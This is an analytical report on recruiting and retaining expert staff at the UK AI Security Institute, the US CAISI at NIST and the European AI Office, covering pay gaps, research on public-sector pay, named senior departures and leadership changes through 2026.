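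The problem predates the current AI boom. Raff (2018), in *Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government*, calculated that the average American data scientist earned $120,931, equal to the middle of the highest General Schedule grade. An agency that matched this salary would have to hire at that grade, leaving the recruit with no chance of promotion and almost no chance of a raise. Raff suggested using contractors to get around the pay scale. He worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor that could benefit from the suggestion, but agencies do use contractors in this way.

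The European AI Office follows the EU's staff rules, which fix pay by grade and have no equivalent of AISI's technical allowance. In 2024 it advertised its first technology specialist jobs as contract posts in function group IV, which covers graduate-level work. Basic pay in that group starts at a little over €4,000 a month, though experienced recruits start higher. Staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who move to Brussels from abroad usually get a further 16%. The Office's lead scientific adviser post had a much higher grade, with basic pay above €13,000 a month. That is close to AISI's Level 7 before tax and may well be higher after tax. The Commission's pay disadvantage is therefore probably greatest among the younger engineers who would run most of its tests.

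### Why a gap does not predict who leaves

A pay gap is at best a leading indicator, a figure that moves before the one it helps to predict. It measures the pressure on people to leave, and some of them will resist it. An expert with an outside offer has a reason to go when

outside pay − government pay > value of the job's other attractions + cost of moving

Suppose two AISI researchers each earn £90,000 and could each earn £315,000 at Anthropic, a gap of about £116,000 a year after tax. If one would give up £150,000 a year to keep working for the public and the other only £50,000, the second will probably leave and the first will stay. Salary tables don't show how much pay each researcher would give up, and job adverts don't show who could get an offer. A researcher whom Anthropic would turn down doesn't face this gap.

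AISI's current staff accepted a large pay gap when they joined, so the same gap today gives them no new reason to resign unless their mortgage or family circumstances have changed. A widening gap is a better warning that staff may leave. AISI's has been widening because its salary bands have not changed while Anthropic's maximum has risen.

A wide pay gap can coexist with low turnover. If the researchers who care most about money never apply, those who join will be the least likely to leave for higher pay. The separation rate would then look healthy even though the institute had lost most of its potential recruits before they applied. Analysts should therefore look at rejected offers as well as resignations, ideally with the salary each candidate took instead.

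### What research says about pay

The best evidence on public pay and recruitment comes from Mexico. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a drive to hire community development agents for poor municipalities. The programme randomly assigned each recruitment site an advertised salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher intelligence test scores and higher previous earnings. It also raised the share of candidates who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points. The economists estimated that each 1% increase in pay increased the supply of recruits by roughly 2%.

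They also tested the common worry that high public salaries attract people who care less about the public. Applicants at the better-paid sites showed at least as much motivation for public service as those at the other sites. But in a 2019 experiment with health promoters in Uganda, Erika Deserranno found that when recruiters gave the impression that the work paid well, more people applied but some of the most public-spirited candidates stayed away. Anthropic appears to share the worry, since it asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

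The Mexican result supports paying more, but it doesn't show how much more AISI should pay. The experiment compared two salaries, one a third higher than the other, while Anthropic's alignment salaries are around three and a half times those at Level 4. Applying the 2% rule to a gap that large would be guesswork. The experiment also measured who joined, not how long they stayed.

From 2001 North Carolina paid a bonus of $1,800 a year to maths, science and special education teachers in secondary schools with many poor or low-scoring pupils. In *Would Higher Salaries Keep Teachers in High-Poverty Schools?* (2008), Charles Clotfelter and colleagues compared turnover before and after the bonus, and between teachers and schools that qualified and those that did not. The bonus cut turnover among qualifying teachers by about 17%, a large effect for a few per cent of salary. However, a teacher's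 alternative was usually another school on similar pay, and few had offers at three times their salary.

An effect of that size would be hard to see at AISI. If 15 of 100 technical staff would otherwise leave in a year, cutting departures by 17% would keep two or three of them, too few to distinguish from chance.

American financial regulators seem a closer match, because their lawyers and accountants can earn much more at the firms they oversee. In January 2002 Congress allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to pay above the General Schedule, as the banking regulators already did. According to the Government Accountability Office, turnover among the commission's lawyers, accountants and examiners fell from about 15% in 2000 to about 9% in 2001, before the law passed. By then some of those staff had received special pay rates, and the technology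 boom had collapsed, eliminating many outside jobs. Someone who simply compared 2000 with later years would wrongly attribute that fall to the new law. An AI institute could make the same mistake if it raised pay just as the labs stopped hiring.

Over longer periods, the spread of private salaries seems to matter as well as their average. *The Wage Structure and the Sorting of Workers into the Public Sector* (Borjas, 2002) compares public and private pay using decades of American census and survey data. Private pay had become much more unequal since the 1970s while government pay had stayed compressed, and highly skilled workers had become more likely to end up in private jobs. The evidence for a causal link is weaker than in Mexico or North Carolina because other things also changed over those decades. Still, the pattern fits AI research, where a compressed government pay scale loses most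 of its appeal only for the very best people.

Matching the labs on salary alone might be less expensive than it sounds. If AISI's 100 technical staff earned £100,000 on average, raising them all to £260,000 would cost £16 million a year before employer taxes and pensions, about a quarter of the institute's £66 million budget. Raising ten people from £145,000 to £260,000 would cost £1.15 million. The obstacles to the smaller scheme are mostly political, since ministers would have to defend paying civil servants far more than the prime minister. Labs could also respond by raising their own offers, which can include shares that a government doesn't have to give.

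### Reasons to stay that are not pay

AISI's recruiters mainly emphasise attractions other than pay. They promise influence on how governments handle AI, access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, and research free of "product pressure". Staff can publish and work with outside researchers. The Model Transparency advert also offers access to reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before it answers, from several labs' models. Access to models from several labs may be AISI's strongest attraction for a scientist, because a lab's researchers would not normally see a competitor's unreleased model. They do, however, see far more of their own company's models, including how it trained them.

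Some of AISI's other advantages are smaller than they look. Anthropic's London advert lists research papers as part of the work, so a researcher who moves there need not stop publishing. The comparison on family life is mixed. AISI offers at least 25 days of leave plus public holidays, and three weeks of paid parental leave beyond the statutory amount, but its Model Transparency post requires three days a week in the office. Anthropic asks staff to spend a quarter of their working time in the office and to make occasional trips to San Francisco.

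Raff argued that federal managers who could not change the pay scale should focus on what they could control, such as better computers, conference travel and the freedom to choose or decline problems. AISI already offers much of this, including five days a year for learning and money for conferences. Raff presented no original retention data in this position paper, but predicted that staff may follow when an expert leader leaves without training a successor. A departure unrelated to pay could then lead to several others, and the pay gap would help determine where those people went.

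Job adverts show what an employer thinks will attract people, which may differ from what keeps them. AISI's careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving, who found it "extremely motivating" to do technical work among policy experts and civil servants, and Yarin Gal, who praised the institute as a place "where true impact can be made". The page now lists Irving as AISI's former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. Their enthusiasm may have been sincere, and it may have kept them at AISI longer than the salary would have. An annual, anonymous survey asking current staff what outside offer they would accept would be better evidence than testimonials or exit interviews, in which people have reason to be polite.

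## Who has stayed at the UK institute and who has left?

The technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew from one researcher to more than 100 in three years. In 2026, some of its most senior people left or gave up full-time posts. Anyone tracing its staffing history has to combine scattered headcounts, a regulator's list of senior appointments, and announcements by the people who moved or their new employers.

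### Growth since 2023

| Date | Number | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in the parent department, DSIT |
| Later in 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Technical researchers |
| June 2026 | More than 100 | Technical staff |

Hogarth gave the figures for June 2023 and May 2024 in the institute's fourth progress report. The figure of 14 comes from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The latest figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, an advert for a new scientific leader.

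These headcounts set an upper limit on median tenure, even without data on leavers. Even if everyone in post in May 2024 had stayed, more than 60 of the roughly 100 staff in June 2026 would have arrived during the previous 25 months. The median tenure must therefore have been under 25 months, and most of the technical staff were not there for the institute's first year of testing.

If AISI grew steadily, its headcount rose by about 78% a year. The formula for mean tenure in a growing organisation then gives about 18 months at an exit rate of 0.1 a year and about 14 months at a rate of 0.3. That difference is too small for mean tenure to show how well AISI keeps its people.

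### Recruits from the labs and from Oxford

Before becoming AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. He left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and started work in April 2024. Irving gave two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed a clear view of the risks. He also thought that senior researchers were even scarcer in technical work close to policy than in safety work inside the labs. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice. He had also been uneasy about doing safety work at a lab, because it speeds up AI progress as well as making AI safer.

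Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Chris Summerfield became a research director, and between them, he and Irving had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor and another research director, has since left, though the institute does not say when or why.

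AISI could not have hired many of these people through the usual civil service process, which requires fair and open competition and tends to be slow. In 2024 it told the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a new kind of permission called a class approval. AISI could fill certain types of role without asking permission for each appointment, as long as it held technical and behavioural interviews and reported whom it had appointed. The Commission allowed a small number of appointments at first and raised the limit once it trusted AISI's reporting.

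The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whose temporary appointments AISI reported between April and October 2025. Each appointment was approved for 24 months, and all 15 people were paid or graded at the level of a civil service director. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several software and research engineers.

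If each approval ran from the date of the report, all 15 would lapse between April and October 2027, six of them on the same day. Some people had probably started earlier, so their approvals would lapse sooner. Anyone staying longer would presumably need a new approval or a post won in open competition. AISI could lose a good part of its senior technical staff in 2027 even if nobody resigns, but it could prevent much of that loss by starting the paperwork early.

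The 15 are only some of the senior staff, because the list leaves out people hired through open competition, those on lower pay, and anyone whose name the government withheld for confidentiality. But temporary contracts seem to be common at AISI. DSIT's *Response* to questions about appointments made since July 2024 said that many of the department's recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute, some hired short-term because the civil service lacked their skills.

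### The alignment researchers who founded Resolution

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving, a little over two years after he started. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute "my favourite job to date" and said he was leaving "for family reasons" to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit. He did not mention pay. He said he would stay on as an adviser, and he invited experienced research directors to apply for his job.

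His account of that job suggests he would be hard to replace. Within days of arriving, he had checked the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, and 20% on broader questions. By the end he spent 20% on alignment and divided the rest among most of AISI's research teams. A new recruit could take over the alignment research fairly quickly, but would need time to learn enough about the other teams to advise them.

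Some of what he built did not depend on his staying. He helped start a Safety Case Team, which AISI later split into several teams working on different risks. He also wrote that AISI had a "deep bench" of talent and that government bureaucracy had become less of an obstacle over time, but he was recruiting for AISI when he wrote this, so he had a reason to describe it favorably.

The nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, brought together researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study neural networks. Resolution's launch announcement listed three founders from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. It also said that "more researchers" from the Alignment Team were joining, which implies that at least five people went from AISI to Resolution. Neither organisation appears to have published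 the size of the Alignment Team, so five people could have been most of it or a small part.

The founders said they had not joined an AI company because, if they found only obstacles to making AI safe, it would be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also believed that safety research at the labs had narrowed to too few approaches. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, but he changed his mind while at AISI and later called his earlier view "a bad take".

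More AISI staff may join Resolution, which wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders admitted that recruiting from the same small pool as everyone else might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. Its main office is in Berkeley, but some researchers work remotely from London, so AISI staff might not have to move.

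It also has the money to hire them. Its $160 million grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution. At $1.30 to the pound, the base alone is about £83 million, compared with AISI's budget of £66 million a year, although the grant may have to last several years. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation with the funder.

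The Alignment Team's best-documented work at the AI Security Institute (AISI) was the Alignment Project, a grant programme of about £30 million. AISI reports that by June 2026 it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams worldwide. Those teams can continue without the people who chose them, but AISI still needs someone who can judge the quality of their results.

It is less clear what happened to the research that AISI did itself. In October 2026 AISI still listed alignment among its research areas. It had reported in April 2025 that Benjamin Hilton had been appointed head of alignment. An undated advert names him as the hiring manager for a new team, which AISI says will study how AI agents could cause harm and what the government could do about it, with Irving as its adviser. Irving may have taken on that role before or after he left. Most likely, some alignment work continues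 with fewer senior people, but AISI has not said how many researchers still do it.

### New leaders and a new department

AISI has had three directors since the summer of 2025, and the first two stayed in government after leaving the job. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, became DSIT's interim director general for AI that August, a post that included responsibility for AISI, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, succeeded him. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as a sign of AISI's focus on national security. Beaumont returned to GCHQ after about a year.

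Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) misleadingly presented both as new arrivals. De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, had helped to set up the institute while advising the government. He returned to the civil service in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Staff records would list him as a recent joiner, although he has known the institute since it began.

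Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had hardly been away from the institute. According to an official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, the earlier posts were head of safety in the taskforce that became AISI in 2023 and then several leadership roles at the institute, the last as deputy director of the Research Unit, responsible for research strategy and for the technical and evaluation teams. Burnikell's stay of more than three years is the longest documented among the current executives. Burnikell is a career civil servant who had previously worked on the pandemic and on housing Ukrainian refugees. People with this background can maintain an institute's relationships and routines when the scientists change, but they would not normally design new tests for dangerous capabilities.

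In June 2026 AISI also advertised for a chief research officer to lead the institute jointly with the director and set its technical direction. Applicants needed a substantial record of original research on frontier AI. The salary was £230,000 to £240,000, well above AISI's ordinary technical bands and the £100,000 to £162,500 it offered for the director's post. AISI expected the new officer to stay for at least a year, but the contract did not require it. A year is a short time to build a research programme, which suggests that the government did not think it could ask for more.

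The institute may still have no chief research officer. UKTN's report on the August appointments did not mention one, and the November letter to Andy Burnham came from de Zoete and Burnikell.

In August 2025 Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser and began to split her time between that job and AISI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. For the next year the institute had only part of its chief technology officer's time, which a headcount would not show.

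Jade Leung stepped down as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026 "due to personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office said she would continue to give strategic advice but did not specify her hours. It promised a new AI adviser for the Prime Minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

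These leadership changes overlapped with the break-up of DSIT, which the new Burnham government announced in July 2026. The decision worried some members of the House of Lords. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, said any such reorganisation would take 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models. He asked for reassurance that AISI would not lose momentum, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Ruth Anderson replied for the government that the AI minister would now attend cabinet.

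Computer Weekly's account of the debate covers funding and strategy but not staff contracts or pay. The government's website now lists the AI Security Institute (AISI) under the Cabinet Office, while the institute's own site still describes it as part of DSIT. So far the move looks like a change of employer on paper, and there is no public sign that anyone lost a job over it. It may matter more for careers, because DSIT's Sovereign AI Unit went to a new business department and its digital service to the culture department. A researcher who wants to join either team now has to change departments.

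Irving announced his departure two months before the break-up, so the break-up does not explain it. Leung gave only personal reasons for leaving. If the move has unsettled other staff, the effect may not appear until 2027, when many of the temporary appointments are also due to end.

Recruitment had also slowed by then. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute listed no technical vacancies on its careers page, although its home page had described it as "scaling quickly" a month earlier. A hiring round may simply have ended, since one of its adverts had closed on 30 September. The reorganisation or a limit on spending could also explain the lack of vacancies.

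### Why the known exits do not give a turnover rate

Public announcements name eight people who have left a post at AISI. One is Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on strategy with AISI's executives for two years and left in October 2026 to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation in AI. When the foundation announced her appointment, it said that the institute had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in that time, a total that includes policy and operations staff.

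| Person | Post at AISI | Date of change | What they did next | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Oliver Ilott | Director | August 2025 | Senior post in DSIT | Promotion |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Announced May 2026 | Resolution, and adviser to AISI | Family reasons |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Alignment Team | 2026 | Resolution | Not given |
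| Jacob Pfau | Alignment Team | 2026 | Resolution | Not given |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | August 2026 | Returned to GCHQ | Not given |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | September 2026 | Vice-chair of AISI, and part-time fellow at Hoover | Personal circumstances |
| Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy principal | October 2026 | Chief executive of a charity | Not given |

At least six people left technical or scientific posts in 2026, if the count includes Leung and assumes two unnamed researchers at Resolution. This count may be incomplete, so it can't give a reliable separation rate. Organisations announce the moves of chief scientists and founders, but a research engineer who resigns may only update a LinkedIn profile. Six departures from a staff of 100 would be a rate of 6%, slightly below the rate for the whole civil service, but another 15 unannounced departures would raise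 it to 21%. The denominator is also uncertain, because "more than 100" could mean 105 or 180.

None of the eight is known to have moved to a frontier lab. Those who left government and whose next employer is publicly known all went to nonprofits. This is weak evidence that AISI is not losing people to the labs, since a lab has little reason to announce hiring a government engineer. The best official source on destinations is DSIT's published list of the jobs that some senior officials take after leaving, with any waiting period or other conditions. DSIT could publish the same information, without names, for all of AISI's technical leavers, which would show how many go to AI companies.

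The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably already has figures on who has stayed and who has left. When it advertised for a deputy director to run talent and operations, it listed retention as one of the job's responsibilities, and retention would be hard to manage without knowing who had left.

The evidence on seniority is clearer. At the start of 2026, AISI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, Irving and Leung, had both led teams at OpenAI. By October, neither worked at AISI full-time. Their successors in the leadership have more experience of government than of AI research. AISI has therefore lost expertise at the top, although advice from Irving and Leung will make up for some of it. Expertise below that level is stronger, since the 15 senior appointments in 2025 included people to lead testing, research and engineering. How many of them remain is not public.

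The record also does not show that low pay drove anyone out. Neither Irving nor Leung gave it as a reason. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with recruiting well despite its lower salaries, but recruiting well does not show how long those people will stay. The salary for the chief research officer suggests that ministers doubted that the usual pay would attract another scientist of Irving's standing.

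## What happened to expert staff in the United States and the European Union?

Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. During her year in charge, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She soon joined Anthropic to lead a team that promotes socially useful applications of its models. This is a clearer case of a move to a frontier lab than any on the British list, although she did not go there to test models.

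NIST, the institute's parent agency, was also losing leaders. Its director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Elham Tabassi, who had been NIST's chief AI adviser and the institute's first chief technology officer, now directs an AI programme at Brookings, a think tank (Lawfare, *Elham Tabassi*). In June 2025 Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, listed seven officials under leadership changes, six of whom were serving in an acting capacity (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

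### Planned and actual dismissals at NIST

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of a programme to subsidise American chip factories and chip research. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as already "gutted". The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported up to 500 planned dismissals, but some of its sources said officials had not yet settled the final scope.

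The planned cuts covered probationary employees, who are usually in their first year and are easier to dismiss. The AI Safety Institute was young, and most of its staff were still on probation, according to Meyer, so the full plan could have come close to shutting it.

The Commerce Department dismissed far fewer people than that. On 3 March it fired 73 probationary employees, 42 of whom worked in the chip programme. Axios (2025) and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) both gave these totals. The dismissals came to about 15% of the planned number and 2% of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Axios also reported that none of the 73 were technical staff.

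Most of the planned dismissals did not follow in March 2025, but some commentary from February treated them as if they had already happened. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, wrote of the firing of "hundreds of AI experts" and compared the 500 with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. But many of the 497 ran chip subsidies or did other work at NIST. Frazier's argument about recruitment is more convincing. He expected experts considering a government job to have second thoughts once they saw how insecure it was, and a well-publicised threat could deter them even if few people lost their jobs.

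If NIST had carried out the whole plan, the institute's average tenure would have gone up. For example, a body with 20 staff who have each served six months and ten who have each served 15 months has a mean tenure of nine months. If it dismisses the 20 newer people, its mean tenure rises to 15 months, even though it has lost two-thirds of its staff.

### Losses across the parent agency

Over 700 people left NIST in 2025, according to APS News (2026), the magazine of the American Physical Society. The American Institute of Physics calculated that the agency shrank by 17%, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce. NIST started with 3,400 people, so it had a net loss of about 580 and probably hired more than a hundred others over the same period.

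Dismissals account for only a small part of the departures. APS News found that about 80 of the people who left had accepted the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation. Together with the 73 dismissals in March, they make up just over a fifth of the total. The rest would include ordinary resignations, retirements, expired contracts and departures under other incentives.

Technical teams that do related work also lost staff. NIST's Computer Security Division, which sets encryption standards, had 95 federal employees in February 2025, along with 65 contractors and guest researchers. It then lost more than 20% of the federal employees through resignation, early retirement and severance offers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its chief, Matthew Scholl, was among those who left, and his deputy took over as acting chief.

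The division belongs to the Information Technology Laboratory. In early 2026 the laboratory's director, Kevin Stine, said it had 289 staff and had lost about 89 in a year, CyberScoop reported. If nobody joined in that time, the laboratory started with about 378 people, and its separation rate was about 27%.

That rate does not apply to the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025, because it is a separate unit that reports directly to NIST's director. CAISI collaborates with the laboratory, which has its own AI programmes, so it may have lost useful colleagues without losing any staff. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have published how many people left CAISI.

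### Three directors in four months

CAISI seems to have had no permanent director for more than a year after Kelly left. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had labelled it a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

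The Commerce Department's account was milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still in the hiring process. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve. In both accounts, the government selected a frontier researcher to run its testing center and changed its mind within days. The accounts differ on whether he ever really started, and personnel records could show a resignation, a dismissal or nothing.

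His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Fall knew how to manage government science, which takes different expertise from training or testing frontier models.

Fall resigned in July 2026. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, and asked for the reasons. The evidence of an ouster is much weaker for Fall than for Burns, and Khanna's letter elsewhere describes Fall's departure as a resignation.

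Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head of CAISI. He is a mechanical engineer and former dean of engineering at Purdue University (ANSI, 2026), and had started his first federal job less than three weeks earlier. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November ABC News reported that Raman was still acting head while also running the rest of NIST.

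### Resignation, dismissal and political removal

These American exits are of three kinds, and each has a different remedy.

| Kind of exit | Who decides | American example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | The expert | Kelly | Better pay, more interesting work, a clear future for the body |
| Dismissal | The employer | The 73 probationary staff at NIST | Stable budgets, exemptions for scarce skills |
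| Political removal | Elected leaders or their appointees | Burns | A fixed term, or a law that limits the grounds for removal |

An institute that averages 40 staff and loses six in a year has a separation rate of 15%. If all six left for better-paid jobs, and a raise would have kept half of them, the raise would have cut the rate to 7.5%. If managers dismissed all six to meet a target for job cuts, the raise would have saved none of them and might have given managers more reason to cut them. Burns took a government job after working at two frontier labs, so pay does not explain his exit either.

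The categories overlap. Kelly announced her own departure, but she was a Biden appointee under a new president and may have expected to lose the job anyway. An employee who accepts a severance payment chooses to leave, but the employer wanted someone to go. One kind of exit can also cause another. If a minister removes a director and five colleagues resign in protest, the records will show one removal and five resignations, although a single decision led to all six. An analyst should therefore check whether resignations cluster after a political event, as well as reading the reason code on each person's file.

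Political removal also affects people who never join. A researcher at Anthropic who might have applied to CAISI in May 2026 knew what had just happened to Burns, and someone at another lab might worry about a future dispute between their own company and the White House. CAISI needs people who have worked on frontier models, so a rule that treats such experience as a sign of disloyalty would exclude many of its best candidates, and a count of departures would not include them.

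Congress has considered giving CAISI a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee debated in June 2026, would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. Transformer argued that a law would make the center harder to abolish and might help it attract talent. A law would probably do less to protect a future director in Burns's position, unless it also restricted the president's power to remove the director.

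### How many experts CAISI has now

CAISI does not publish a count of its technical staff. The best available comparison is from Transformer, which reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that ratio holds for technical staff, and the British institute has only slightly more than 100 of them, CAISI has around 30. This estimate could easily be wrong by half, because Transformer did not define "staff" and both figures are lower bounds.

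The budget implies a similar number of staff. Assuming each person costs $250,000 in salary, benefits and overheads, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Transformer put the year's funding at about $15 million because it included a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The center has to repay that loan, so it is a poor way to fund permanent posts.

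CAISI also stopped recruiting. In March 2026 it was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). By 30 September none of its six teams was hiring (NIST, *Careers at CAISI*). Those teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. If the center's roughly 30 technical staff are evenly divided, each team has about five people, and two resignations from the cyber team could remove 40% of the center's expertise in that field. The only remaining way in is a research fellowship that takes applicants for the applied systems team twice a year.

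When CAISI resumes recruiting, it will still have a narrower pool of candidates than the labs, because it employs only US citizens and generally expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office may help it hire researchers who live near the labs, but may also make it easier for the labs to hire them away.

In July, the center still had at least one scientist of the highest standing: Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Transformer reported that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Whether it still does depends partly on the plan, reported in October, to move three senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to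 a White House office. If they stay in their jobs under that arrangement, the retention figures will not change, but critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress their findings. Supporters think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money.

### What CAISI produced during the upheaval

The public record suggests that staffing figures do not track performance closely, since CAISI's output did not consistently fall when NIST lost people and rise when it recruited.

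| Period | Staff and leadership | Known work |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | Kelly leaves; NIST dismisses 73 people | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic already in place |
| September 2025 | NIST shrinking, no permanent director | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models |
| April–May 2026 | Burns removed, Fall appointed | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 2026 | Fall in post | Reported order to stop publishing |
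| July 2026 | Fall resigns, Raman takes over | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute |

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, listed both DeepSeek evaluations in a June letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. He credited the center with exposing serious security weaknesses in the Chinese company's models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI published the first evaluation in the same year that NIST lost more than 700 people, so the losses elsewhere in the agency did not stop its work. CAISI may have kept the relevant team by luck.

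The interruption in June 2026 came from an order, and there is no sign that a staff shortage caused it. On 2 June, a week before that order was first reported, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. So some of the US government's expertise in testing AI may be growing inside the intelligence services, where outsiders cannot count the staff or the reports.

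CAISI still published some assessments after the order. NIST lists one of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after news of the order broke. In July CAISI and its British counterpart found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna's narrower complaint was that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though it was supposed to study them under the administration's own AI plan. All the assessments known to have appeared since June concern Chinese models, so the order may mainly have affected results on American ones.

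Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI's staff is less than a third the size of the British institute's, which could explain the difference. It could also reflect differences in what the two bodies look for or what they allow companies to publish.

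CAISI had even less influence. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department restricted them, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what that model could do. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which depended on a contest among the president's advisers. The center had kept capable people and they had tested the model, but no one in government had to listen to them. Retained expertise is at most a necessary condition for state capacity in a case like this, and more hiring would not have fixed the problem.

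### The European AI Office

The European AI Office has had no comparable public purge. When the Commission set out the Office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, and the Office appears to have reached that target, judging by the total Henna Virkkunen later gave the European Parliament. The Office first advertised posts for outside technology specialists in 2024, so none of those recruits could have served three years by December 2026. Anyone in its AI safety unit who has been at the Commission longer probably came from the Commission's existing staff, and may know European law better than frontier models.

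The most senior scientific post, that of lead scientific adviser, took longer to fill. The Commission was still advertising it in late 2024, about six months after the Office began work. A regulator with growing duties would have vacancies even if nobody left, so open posts are poor evidence of departures.

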